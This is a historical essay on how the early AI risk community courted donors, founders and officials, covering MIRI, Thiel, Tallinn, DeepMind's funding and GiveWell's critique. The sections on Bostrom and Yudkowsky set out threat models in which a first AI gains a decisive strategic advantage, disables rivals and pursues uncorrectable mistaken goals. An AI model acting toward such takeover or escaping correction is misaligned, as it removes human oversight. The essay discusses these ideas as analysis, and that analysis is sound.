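# Elite persuasion and donor cultivation in early AI risk work, and what came of them

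## What elite persuasion meant and who took part

From the early 2000s, a small network of researchers, writers and donors worked on the risk that future artificial intelligence (AI) would cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Until 2023, most of them tried to lower that risk through elite persuasion, which means convincing the few people who seem to control an outcome rather than the wider public. They tried to convince scientists and entrepreneurs who might build such systems, philanthropists who could pay for research, and officials who might one day regulate the technology. Part of this work was donor cultivation, or building long relationships with wealthy people so that they fund a cause and lend it their standing.

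Members of the network call their subject AI safety, which means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. They focus mainly on catastrophic harm from very capable systems. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the practice of viewing AI in terms of existential risk back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, later supplied much of the field's staff and money.

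A different community works on AI ethics, and its main subjects include bias, discrimination and privacy. The two communities overlap in places, but *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of the safety side, treats them as distinct movements that have often quarrelled over attention and funding.

### Two routes to a safer outcome

In 2010 or 2016, most people who feared an AI catastrophe took that fear to the few people likely to build, fund or regulate the technology, rather than to the public. The field "excluded the public by design", according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* in the news publication Transformer. In a 2025 report, the research group Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, called most advocacy on AI "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

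Behind the choice lay a theory of change, an account of how a group's actions are supposed to lead, step by step, to the outcome it wants. The plans and recollections of the people involved suggest a chain of four steps:

1. Donors pay a few thinkers to work out why advanced AI might be dangerous and what might prevent the harm.
2. The thinkers convince AI researchers and the founders of AI companies, who then take more care over what they build.
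3. Support from well-known scientists and successful companies makes the subject respectable, so that a young researcher can work on it without damage to a career and a civil servant can raise it without ridicule.
4. When governments turn their attention to AI, officials ask the people who have studied the danger longest, and act on the advice.

An early version of the first three steps appears in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The institute, a Californian non-profit, planned to look for researchers at universities and mathematics olympiads, and to befriend professors who could tell their students about its ideas. It would write to donors more regularly and list them on its website. It expected published research to raise its credibility and so attract money and talented collaborators, who would produce more research. The plan limited outreach to the general public to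 "targeted interactions", such as interviews with selected radio programmes and websites. None of the plan's three core strategies involved government. Officials became part of the chain later, once there was a group of experts to advise them.

The rival strategy, public campaigning, has fewer steps. Campaigners explain the danger to the public through the press, protests and local groups, and worried voters put pressure on legislators. Legislators then pass laws, or governments sign treaties, that bind every company, including those whose leaders remain unconvinced.

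That last feature is the main attraction of the public route, because the elite chain depends on goodwill. A founder who takes the danger seriously may think differently ten years later, with investors to satisfy, and a competitor may never have agreed in the first place. But the public route requires far more at the start. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) judged it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change. He warned that building a mass movement takes decades and much luck, and that history books mostly cover the movements that succeeded. He also thought that the first group to build a sufficiently capable AI might settle the outcome for everyone, in which case convincing a majority would not be enough.

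Eighteen years later, in an April 2026 post titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argued for the other chain. He held that no company's self-restraint and no single country's ban would be enough, and called for a global treaty to restrict the specialised hardware that the most capable AI systems run on.

### Insider work, public campaigning and the ground between

Insider work seeks influence through jobs, advice and private access, while public campaigning uses protest, mass media and voter pressure. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 essay by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) who has tried both, describes the difference. In this account, insiders talk directly to whoever is in charge of AI in an administration. They try to be useful to that person, often on topics outside their main concern, in the hope that an official who trusts them will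 listen when that concern comes up. They choose their words carefully and settle for small improvements. Outsiders are freer to say what they believe about extinction, and they count press mentions and audience size as signs of progress.

The essay acknowledges that these are caricatures. A briefing for a member of parliament, for example, is a kind of private access, but it may be quite visible and part of a public campaign. The essay also concedes that insider work has a weakness, because access to ministers and their advisers depends on who holds office and can end with an election.

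Before 2023, insider work mostly meant taking a job. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the typical advocate as working on a safety team at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI systems), in government, or at a think tank. The way the field described its problem also steered people toward specialist jobs. Campos and Schiff point out that it first presented AI risk as a set of technical puzzles for computer scientists, whereas animal welfare and climate campaigners presented their causes as social problems. In 2012, someone worried about alignment who was not a mathematician or programmer could do little except give money, and had no equivalent of giving up meat out of concern for farm animals.

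Even so, some of the strategy's best-known moments were entirely public. The Singularity Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people and coverage in *Time* and *The New York Times*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI that far exceeds human ability, became a bestseller. That same year, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon. There were also open letters, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records several thousand signatures on the Asilomar AI Principles, a statement from a January 2017 conference in California.

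Much of this publicity was still aimed at a small audience. The Asilomar principles drew their weight from the AI researchers who signed them. In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute valued Yudkowsky's popular books on rationality partly because their readers "may contain the technical researchers we need". So the label "elite persuasion" fits much work that anyone could read or attend. It differs from public campaigning in whom the persuaders expected to act. Almost nobody before 2023 asked ordinary readers to join a march or write to a legislator, though some groups now do.

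### The people and the organisations

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who later sat on OpenAI's board, has recalled that the early AI risk community had about 50 people. In 2011 the Singularity Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, although Bostrom's institute at Oxford already studied the subject alongside other dangers. The community was too small to run a mass campaign, but its members could get to know some company founders and a few donors.

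The people who took part came from overlapping circles. Campos and Schiff begin their account with transhumanism, a movement that welcomes using technology to go beyond human limits. Around 2010 many transhumanists joined a newer group, the rationalists, who gathered on Yudkowsky's website LessWrong to discuss how to reason better. MIRI (2024), formerly the Singularity Institute, says its main work from about 2006 to 2012 was establishing communities of this kind. It made policy and communications its top priority only in 2024. Effective altruists arrived in growing numbers during the 2010s and brought much larger donors.

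Seven organisations recur throughout the history:

| Organisation | Began | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) | 2000 | Non-profit that Yudkowsky started with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins; source of much early theory about AI risk |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Bostrom's centre at the University of Oxford for the study of existential risks of all kinds; closed in 2024 |
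| DeepMind | 2010 | London AI company, part of Google since 2014 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Non-profit with the physicist Max Tegmark among its founders; organiser of conferences and open letters |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 2014 | Grantmaker that draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI | 2015 | San Francisco lab that began as a non-profit with Musk and Sam Altman among its founders; maker of ChatGPT |
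| Anthropic | 2021 | Company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started; maker of the Claude models |

Open Philanthropy became by far the largest funder. Campos and Schiff put its grants for the field at $330 million by 2023.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at any intellectual task. They were therefore the main targets of persuasion, but the persuaders and the people they hoped to persuade overlapped from early on. Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before he left to start a competitor. Campos and Schiff borrow a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likened the situation to environmental activists and oil executives being close friends. Such friendships gave safety advocates a hearing that outsiders would not have got. The two scholars think the friendships may also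 have made the field's core organisations reluctant to fund anything that looked hostile to the companies.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who noticed the same closeness when they studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found tight networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and an influence on policy out of proportion to the group's size. They also saw a danger that everyone would come to think alike.

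### Judging whether it worked

Any verdict on elite persuasion has to rest on the intermediate steps, because a catastrophe that does not happen leaves nothing to count, whereas an environmental campaigner can measure carbon dioxide or count birds. Human extinction could also happen only once, so there are no earlier cases to learn from. Judging each step requires evidence of whether the right people changed their minds, whether they then acted differently, and whether it would have happened anyway.

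Changes of mind are the easiest to document and to misread. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show what they were willing to endorse in public, but not who convinced them or when. A founder who sought out AI safety thinkers may well have been worried about AI before meeting any of them.

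Action is a harder test of persuasion, because a person can accept only half of an argument. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a hostile 2025 essay in *Palladium* magazine, argues that the safety advocates' great success at persuasion was a disaster. It says they convinced software entrepreneurs that superintelligent AI was achievable and immensely powerful, and that the entrepreneurs then founded OpenAI and other labs to build it. Transformer makes the narrower claim that Bostrom's book was part of the motive for founding OpenAI. The safety community has never settled whether OpenAI's founding was a loss. Campos and Schiff report that one camp prefers OpenAI and Anthropic to less worried competitors such as Meta, while another regards those two companies as the main culprits in speeding up dangerous technology.

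Counterfactual influence is the difference an action made compared with what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who wins a grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, they would probably have found her results without her, and the grant achieved much less than one would infer from her publications. The same reasoning applies to an adviser whose proposal appears in a law, if several other groups had also recommended that proposal.

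Insider work is especially difficult to judge. A co-founder of CeSIA estimates in *The invisible side of AI governance* that 70% of the organisation's work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker, so outsiders often have only the participants' word for what happened. The co-founder measures success partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour, of the campaign group ControlAI, objects that officials tend to cite language they already found acceptable. If so, a high count may mean that the adviser has adapted to the officials.

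## Why a few actors were thought to decide how AI turns out

Convincing a handful of people is a sensible strategy only if a handful of people will settle the outcome. The main arguments that they would are in the 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky and in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The case rests on four assumptions, and any one of them could fail while the others held:

- Only a few projects will reach very advanced AI early enough to matter.
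- The first of them may gain a lead that no rival can close.
- Its builders' design choices will be hard or impossible to undo.
- Argument can change what those builders do.

### From a small lead to a permanent one

Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one determined group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. A law requiring AI researchers to report their safety plans is majoritarian, because it works if most researchers comply and the rest can do only limited damage.

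He doubted that AI would leave as much room for error. He feared that the first group whose AI crossed certain thresholds of intelligence, such as the ability to keep improving itself, might settle the outcome, and he called this a first-mover effect. His example was humans, who differ only slightly from chimpanzees but crossed a few thresholds earlier and ended up with all the technology. If AI follows the same pattern, someone has to get one system right before anybody else builds a careless one.

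Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate how likely a sudden jump in AI progress was, but he argued that preparing for one was the safer choice. Most projects could still adopt the results of that preparation if progress turned out to be slow, whereas a plan designed for slow progress would fail catastrophically if the jump came.

Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The speed depends on how much skilled design effort goes into the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. As the system improves, it can do more of the design work itself. Once it does most of that work, a point Bostrom called the crossover, progress probably accelerates. He thought a slow takeoff was possible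 but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

Nick Bostrom defines a project as having a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are great enough for it to dominate the world completely. To see whether a leader might get that far ahead, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union had raced to build, including the atomic bomb and the satellite. The second country succeeded between about one month and five years after the first. If an AI takeoff were fast, the leading project would complete it before a rival even a few months behind had begun its own.

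A moderate takeoff could have the same result. Suppose it takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and three more to get from there to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its closest rival reached the crossover, and could use that time to disable the rival.

Bostrom also thought that an AI with such an advantage would be more likely than a human government to use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. Aversion to risk, the difficulty of holding a conspiracy together and the prospect of losses in war can all restrain people, but they need not restrain an AI. The AI would then pursue whatever goals its designers had given it, including any mistaken ones, and nobody could correct them.

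He was less sure who the builders would be. They might be a very large programme or a small team, and he could not exclude a lone hacker. But he distinguished the people who build a technology from those who decide what happens to it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators, but the US government directed it. He also used the bomb as an example of persuasion, because the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter that would persuade President Roosevelt.

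Bostrom suggested that activists plan mainly for scenarios in which private individuals can do the most, even if they think it more likely that states and other large players will end up in control. In these scenarios, the large players remain oblivious, or early efforts affect when and in what spirit they join in. He also recommended a network of donors who were well informed about existential risk, because the first funders could shape the culture of the field.

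Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from similar premises. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The institute would gather people who could map out the theoretical problems, and it would find the money to pay them. Under this plan, MIRI most needed to convince donors and mathematicians.

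### A race in which every team knows the danger

If the first project wins everything, a careful team may lose to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry, in which n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

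Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, represents how much skill matters. When μ is large, skimping on safety does little to help a team win.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds risk to the races it would have won anyway. The loss from that is ε/n, because each of the n teams is equally likely to win. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is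 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

They then solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
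| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners on safety. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ (the importance of skill) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others.

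Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams build trust, share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims. They did not suggest warning people about AI, which would not help in their model because every team already knows exactly how likely it is to cause a disaster and skimps on safety anyway. Persuasion can help only by making a team care less about who wins, or by making it careful even when that lowers its chance of winning.

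The paper does not work out what happens if advocates convert just one team, but its assumptions are enough to calculate it. Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 that know neither their own capability nor each other's will each settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Suppose somebody convinces one team to take full precautions, even if it loses the race as a result. If the other team carries on as before, the converted team wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls only to 44%. If the other team realises that it can now be more careful and raises its own safety to about 0.82, the risk falls to 12%, so most of the benefit comes from the unconverted team's reaction.

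### Whether elites would manage unaided

Persuasion would also achieve little if the people in charge were going to act wisely anyway. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, considered this possibility in a post titled *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* By elites he meant the world's most powerful decision-makers, in companies and governments.

He gave several reasons for concern. Otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had believed AI was imminent had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. AI might also arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

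He weighed these against an argument for hope, whose basic structure he credited to Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model. He argued that progress in areas such as vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth, so visible signs would probably appear before very advanced AI arrived. Elites who saw the signs would take safety measures, as they had against asteroids. Selfish leaders would have more reason to prevent an AI disaster than to limit climate change. They could find good advice through simple methods, such as asking Nobel laureates, and early AI systems might help make later ones safe.

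Muehlhauser presented this argument without endorsing it. He replied that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals above 10%. He also expected any measures elites did take to be insufficient.

In a second post that June, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, which he said were not representative of any group. The cryptographer Wei Dai predicted a last-minute scramble to slow AI down, probably too late. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful. He pointed out that armies had used only two nuclear weapons in war, although more than 10,000 existed. He also argued that an AI catastrophe would threaten people alive today, so even leaders with no interest in the distant future would want to prevent it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,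 expected society to face each difficult control problem only after practicing on slightly easier ones.

The answer "probably not" only partly supports elite persuasion. The strategy makes sense only if leaders are too careless to manage AI well on their own but attentive enough to change course when someone explains the danger. Muehlhauser's examples of ignored warnings suggest that leaders will not manage well on their own, but they are also evidence that leaders will not listen. The most promising targets would be people who had not yet thought about the subject and had no money or reputation at stake, which is a reason to reach them early, as Bostrom advised.

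### What one conversion is worth

The value of trying to persuade an actor can be written as the chance that the actor turns out to be decisive, times the chance of persuading them, times the resulting cut in risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lab has a 20% chance of building the system that settles the outcome, that advocates have a 10% chance of persuading its founder, and that a persuaded founder would make a catastrophe 10 percentage points less likely if the lab did build that system. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.2 percentage points.

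That is a one-in-500 chance of averting a catastrophe, perhaps for the price of a few dinners and a conference. If power were spread evenly over a thousand actors, the same effort spent on one of them would be worth only 0.001 points. Elite persuasion is appealing almost entirely because of the assumption that there are few people to persuade.

The benefit shrinks if rivals do not take the same precautions. The precautions may slow the lab down and reduce its chance of being decisive from 20% to 5%, which leaves an expected benefit of 0.05 points. The benefit can also turn negative if the warnings draw in new builders, as the *Palladium* essay holds they did with OpenAI. Suppose the advocates' efforts have a 5% chance of inspiring a competing lab, and another competitor raises the overall risk by 5 points. The expected harm is then 0.25 points, more than the entire original benefit.

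Open Philanthropy later relied on similar reasoning about leverage when it sought influence at OpenAI. Nobody could measure any of the quantities that this reasoning depended on. Whether such an effort does more good than harm may depend on the chance that it creates a new competitor, which an enthusiastic advocate can easily leave out.

### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed the idea of a sudden lead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called him one of the most informed critics of a "local" intelligence explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big software innovation and quickly overtakes the world. Hanson regards "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks, which depend on many different tools. To overtake everyone, a project would have to improve those tools faster than the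 rest of the world combined. If better software makes it easier to improve software further, outsiders benefit too. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith could forge "industry" and wave it about in the town square.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson added that it is quite rare for technical advances to be very uneven, for one technology to improve many abilities at once, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. If he is right, no single founder is likely to be decisive, and rules that bind a whole industry would matter more than private conversations.

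A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the first two rarities are linked, because a system able to improve itself would bring both. Hanson, relying on past economic trends, expected the next shift to a faster-growing economy to take roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that there was a trend but finds no rule of inference that justifies extending it to AI.

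Christiano took a middle position in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast changes could produce a decisive lead, especially if they surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if its research specialty suddenly became the most important kind. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to consider AI exceptional. The disagreement with Hanson is therefore mostly about speed, and in 2014 there was no good evidence to settle it.

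Another difficulty is that states might intervene. Christiano thought a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized than to conquer anyone. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* holds that the armed forces of powerful countries would have to be very naive to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. Bostrom himself expected governments to try to nationalise any project they thought was close to takeoff. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treated advanced AI as a problem for states, with precedents in how they had handled earlier dangerous technologies.

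One reply is that officials can be persuaded too. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) discusses what governments should want as superintelligence approaches, including better ways to solve global coordination problems. It also raises the possibility of favouring paths that give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world if cooperation failed. That suggestion shows how easily the premise can become a reason to race, since anyone who believes the winner decides everything may prefer to win. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* records that Anthropic's Dario Amodei later wrote of "robust military superiority" as a source of American leverage once powerful AI exists.

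Commercial pressure weakens the effect of persuasion even on people who have been convinced. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quoted in his second post, compared investment in AI to a bet on a racehorse whose defeat would end the world. Money would be worthless after a defeat, so the gambler can ignore that outcome and bets everything on the horse. Bostrom worried about a project that has spent years and millions of dollars, is close to a profitable product, and then learns that a completely different design would be safer. Its leaders would be strongly tempted to find fault with the evidence.

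Some optimists thought self-interest would also give AI developers reasons to cooperate and to keep their systems under control. Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, observed that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, which gives competitors a reason to cooperate. Christiano expected companies to have strong economic incentives to fix systems they could not properly control. Bostrom proposed that companies make promises early, before anyone knows who will win. For example, a founder might pledge that the company will share with all of humanity any profits above a trillion dollars a year, which costs almost nothing to promise at that stage.

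### The premise in December 2026

Few organisations lead AI development in December 2026, though they are large companies rather than the small teams Bostrom thought possible. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone run a copy) are Chinese and some months behind.

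None of the three has yet gained a lasting lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 with a record score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and eight days later the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. So far, this looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. But Bostrom found gaps of months in several of his historical races, and he thought such a gap would be decisive only if the last stretch was very fast. AI systems already do a growing share of the leading labs' research, and he expected this kind of feedback to speed up progress.

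Design choices have not become permanent yet either. A company can still correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, although nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Governments can also force a withdrawal. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the resulting arrangements as a licensing system in practice. Officials would now have to be near the top of any list of the few people worth persuading.

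## The Singularity Institute and its first donors, 2000–2014

The Singularity Institute was the first organisation to act on these arguments, but Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded it in July 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI dates the institute's turn to the alignment problem to around 2003.

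Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the early dates. The institute began taking donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. Two years later, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". Tyler Emerson became director in 2004, and in February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had many more wealthy technologists.

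Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the institute's early donors. In the winter of 2005–06 he offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000, and supporters gave enough to claim all of it. He joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University that May and ran one every year until 2012, mostly in the Bay Area or New York.

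Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the institute's staff about its accounts in an interview. According to his published notes (Karnofsky, 2011), the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous twelve months, including $250,000 from Thiel. Without Thiel's money, its income would have fallen $50,000 to $250,000 short of its costs.

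The institute's Summit also made a small profit. Its fellowship programme, which brought promising people to live and work with the staff for a few months, had nearly recovered its costs in donations.

Thiel's beliefs are less clear. After watching him speak at Summits, Karnofsky thought that Thiel probably disagreed with the institute, since he seemed to favour faster innovation in general while the institute expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suggested that Thiel might be donating to support the conference, or out of a general interest in ambitious technology.

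### Tallinn looks for a rebuttal

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, took the argument itself more seriously. He was sceptical at first. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* dates his change of mind to March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport. Staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn then spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal, and found nobody.

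Jaan Tallinn became a donor to the institute, and from December 2010 to January 2011 he and another supporter, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to it up to $125,000. Tallinn and Labenz (2018) recall in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* that he also gave a talk at one of the Summits.

Few donors check a charity's reasoning that way, but the check was weaker than it sounds. Karnofsky told the staff that he too had seen few decisive answers to their arguments, and suggested that the people best placed to answer might be ignoring them.

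### DeepMind at the Summit

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco about how the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep. His opening slide showed the logo of DeepMind, a company nobody had mentioned in public before. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine account of the company's history, describes the lecture as an alibi. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel, who funded the conference.

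Hassabis used his chance to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Business Insider, retelling a New York Times report, says he explained how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. This was DeepMind's first significant investment and nine times what he had given the institute in the year before Karnofsky's interview.

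Besides providing a venue, the institute may have helped the founders meet their first funder. Alton writes in *The end is nigh*, an article in The Spectator, that Yudkowsky played a role in introducing them. Legg had already commented on one of Yudkowsky's online essays about AI safety.

Tallinn invested in DeepMind later. The forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* gave the impression that both men had funded the company from the start. Tallinn replied in the comments that he took no part in the first round, and that his fund invested in the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also served on its board, according to Semafor. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he recalled knowing Hassabis since about 2011, which fits with his investing after the first round.

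Tallinn feared AI but invested in DeepMind, which was trying to build it. He told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy had been "to displace money that doesn't care". If another investor would have bought the same shares, his purchase gave DeepMind no extra money and replaced an indifferent shareholder with a worried one. Otherwise, his investment was speeding up the work he feared.

Tallinn's reasoning suits his own investment better than Thiel's. By the later rounds DeepMind already had a famous backer, so somebody else would probably have bought Tallinn's 1%. But in 2010 Hassabis thought it worth a year's effort to reach one investor, which suggests he had few good alternatives. He might have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps later or on worse terms. Still, the Summit helped a company whose product its hosts considered potentially lethal, and its part in DeepMind's funding is better documented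 than most claims of influence in this field.

The benefit to safety from Tallinn's stake is harder to find. A 1% shareholder can get access and be heard but has little other power, and Google bought the whole company in 2014. By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including Anthropic, and he judged that "Plan A failed". He complained that AI companies were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. He had been ambivalent from the beginning even about Anthropic, which he considered the most careful of them, because a new lab, even a safety-minded one, added to the competition.

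### Karnofsky and Tallinn argue about tools

The institute's staff had told Karnofsky that Tallinn was one of their two most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky decided to talk to him. GiveWell (2010) had already published Karnofsky's view that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he doubted that giving to the institute would help.

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone in May 2011 and then corresponded for several weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, a future co-founder of Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn admitted he knew little of the institute's research. He valued the institute for having pointed out the problem, and the Summit as a place to spread the idea. He also wanted to see more technical tools for safety, though he acknowledged that nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this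 seemed like designing Facebook before the internet existed. He asked whether the institute should work on tools or on raising awareness. Tallinn preferred tools, and Karnofsky questioned whether this team could build them.

Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster above 10%, and compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease or someone trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison. He thought there might be no bomb, or one quite different from what anyone expected, and that people's attempts to defuse it might be what was most likely to set it off.

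Most of the emails concern a design that Karnofsky modelled on Google Maps. The program would predict the result of every possible action, score each result against the user's wishes, and display the best plan, but never carry it out. Tallinn answered that a programmer could easily add a short loop that retrieved the best action and performed it. Groups with competing systems would also have a reason to add one, because waiting for human instructions wastes time.

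Karnofsky accepted that the loop would probably be easy to write. But he argued that the danger would then come from a greedy or reckless owner, who would ignore the institute's safety research anyway. He also expected people with powerful AI tools to surpass all of the institute's work well before any AI could improve itself and act alone.

Karnofsky based part of his case on the history of chess programs. As he understood it, they had become superhuman far more because people wrote good algorithms than because programs taught themselves from the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did teach itself chess from the rules alone, but Karnofsky had allowed that this might be possible in chess. He doubted only that trial and error could produce general intelligence.

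Neither man persuaded the other. Karnofsky said he would change his mind if given a convincing answer on the substance or shown broad agreement among people who ought to know better than he did. The second condition explains why endorsements mattered so much to the institute. Its supporters could vouch for its intelligence, as Tallinn did, but few recognised AI researchers would.

### GiveWell declines to recommend the institute

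A year later, in May 2012, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. The decision was GiveWell's, but the arguments, he stressed, were his own. Karnofsky made three main objections to the institute's case:

- An all-powerful AI with a supposedly "Friendly" goal would still be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred brilliant and experienced people had checked the safety argument, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
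- The institute ignored the difference between a tool, which reports what it has calculated, and an agent, which acts on it. He thought most software was naturally a tool, and that an advanced tool could help people to design a safe agent.
- The institute's scenario required too many things to go a particular way, including a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

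He also criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements or achievements. He said its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational, and that they spent more time on blog posts and rationality training than on the theory they called crucial. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a minute chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. The institute's leaders also rejected this argument, and held that their chance of making a difference was not tiny.

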